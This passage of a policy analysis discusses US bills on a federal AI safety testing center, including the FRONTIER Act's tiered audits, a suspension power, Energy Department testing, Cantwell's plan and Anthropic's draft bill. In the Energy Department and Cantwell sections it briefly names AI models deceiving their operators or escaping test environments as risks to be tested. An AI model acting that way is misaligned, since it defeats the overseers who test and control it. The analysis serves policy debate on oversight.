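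A separate agency would have its own budget and a head who reported directly to the secretary. It could also take on security work, or even regulation, without risking NIST's reputation for neutral measurement. But the center would lose its close connection to NIST's laboratories and be closer to the political officials who have repeatedly changed its leadership. The study would not consider the Energy Department or an independent agency, so it could not settle whether the center belongs in Commerce at all.

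### The case for compulsory audits

Developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary system, so Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft would require some of them to hire private auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The requirement would apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The center would license the auditors, read their reports and order extra audits when it saw a need. Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

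This would have made the center close to a regulator, and the draft did not fully account for the change. It included the same promise that no government would use information given to the center to regulate the company that gave it. The draft also required the center to make referrals to the attorney general, and a developer could have cited the promise to challenge them.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the conflict by giving the regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the secretary would appoint. It complements the House Science bill, also sponsored by Obernolte, which would preserve a voluntary tester that companies can safely confide in, separate from the office that enforces rules. Commerce divided the work in much the same way in 2024.

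The act's duties grow with the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a risk framework, register with the government and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
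| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that a few companies build the most dangerous models, so Congress can regulate those companies and leave startups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Auditors would also get unredacted records and access to staff, which the institute could only request. The companies would pay for the audits, so the government would not have to match industry salaries for every tester it needed.

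The act would not require anyone outside the company to test a model before its release. If a very large developer finished a model in March, two months after its last assessment, the next assessment report might not be due until July. The developer could release the model in the meantime, as long as it published its own risk assessments by release day. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but the act would not require the developer to wait for the results. The act itself also would not require the developer to adopt an assessor's recommendations, though the under secretary's rules might require corrective action in some circumstances.

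The assessors have weaknesses too. The developer chooses and pays them. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The main incentive for assessors to be honest would have to be the threat of losing their license.

A deeper objection is that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even an AI system's ability to help make weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the think tank's comments on a separate federal proposal, raised this problem. That proposal would have had the center develop methods later, together with the companies it was evaluating. The think tank also noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government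 still had not settled which incidents had to be reported.

The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection, because it defines a catastrophic risk by its scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and lists the incidents that developers must report. But it treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could disagree completely about that after examining the same model.

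### A power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The institute's supporters did not ask for this power in 2024. An assessor that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring up to 10 years in prison.

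The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it appears to. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". A secretary could argue that a very capable model presents such a risk whenever it is online. A court would probably expect more than that, but it could overturn a final order only under the deferential standard that applies to most agency decisions.

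The center might still have a role. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the secretary would have to apply any relevant assessment methods the secretary had published, and the center is the obvious office to write them. But the secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

The act would also make section 8 the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies some protection from improvised blocks like the export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. But the protection would depend on the government's stated reason, so officials who cited concerns about foreign espionage could probably still use export law.

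### The case for the Energy Department

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market.

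The Department of Energy is better placed than NIST to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and scientists who already work on nuclear weapons, and the department is used to protecting secrets that foreign governments want. NIST would take years to acquire these advantages.

The Energy Department has less of an advantage in testing whether a model deceives its users or escapes from a test environment, which requires people who study AI systems closely. Developers might also share less with a weapons agency that could keep their product off the market. S. 3952's joint program would use the department's laboratories without moving the center, but it would not compel developers to take part, and compulsion is the main point of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Moving the center to the Energy Department has support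 in Congress, but the House's leading proposals, the 2026 texts, also leave it in Commerce.

### Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft

In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cosponsored S. 3952, which provides for voluntary standards, but by October 7 she wanted developers to meet federal standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a six-point plan under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied.

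The plan has no legislative text and leaves open who would enforce the standards. NIST could write them and leave enforcement to another agency, or it could become a regulator itself. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal. The aide suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division would give several agencies a role but would not settle which one companies should contact first.

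Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors and let the secretary act without going to a judge first.

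That summer's export controls gave Anthropic a serious argument for requiring a court's approval before the government blocks a model, since a judge would make officials produce evidence. But the model could stay available during the court proceedings, which is a poor arrangement if the danger is imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

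The House proposals also face disagreement over state laws. The discussion draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Supporters of those laws would be giving up existing rules in exchange for a federal system that has not yet been built.

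### The case for leaving it to the executive

One argument against any of these bills is that the executive branch can act faster than Congress. Trump's June 2026 order produced a testing framework in about two months, while Congress has spent more than two years failing to codify an office that nearly everyone on the relevant House committee supports. The executive branch can also change its tests as models change, whereas a statute written around today's models may become outdated. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the act.

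Congress also tends to give a small office too much to do. S. 3952 lists 17 functions for the center, including producing a list of high-priority occupations for AI training. The discussion draft lists 27. A secretary with ten or twenty million dollars can choose the three or four functions that matter, but a center required by statute to perform all of them has to spend something on each.

These are good reasons for Congress to let experts choose the tests. They are much weaker reasons to let each administration decide whether the center exists, how much funding it gets and whether its results are published, especially when the current administration has kept both the center's assessments and its own testing framework secret.

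### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that does not pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, had pushed for the committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models during tests. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

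The November elections changed who will write the next bills. Democrats are set to control both chambers in January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which would put Cantwell in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again. The law firm WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

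Those majorities are large, but not large enough to enact compulsory testing if the president opposes it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill that kept testing voluntary, though Democrats who now want more may be less willing to accept it.

The new majorities can affect the center without passing any of these bills. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the center's mission has changed, what evaluations it is doing, and whether turnover in its leadership has damaged its independence. Committees can subpoena test results that the administration has not published. Congress could also set a minimum budget for the center or require it to publish its findings through an annual spending law, which is harder for a president to veto than a stand-alone bill.
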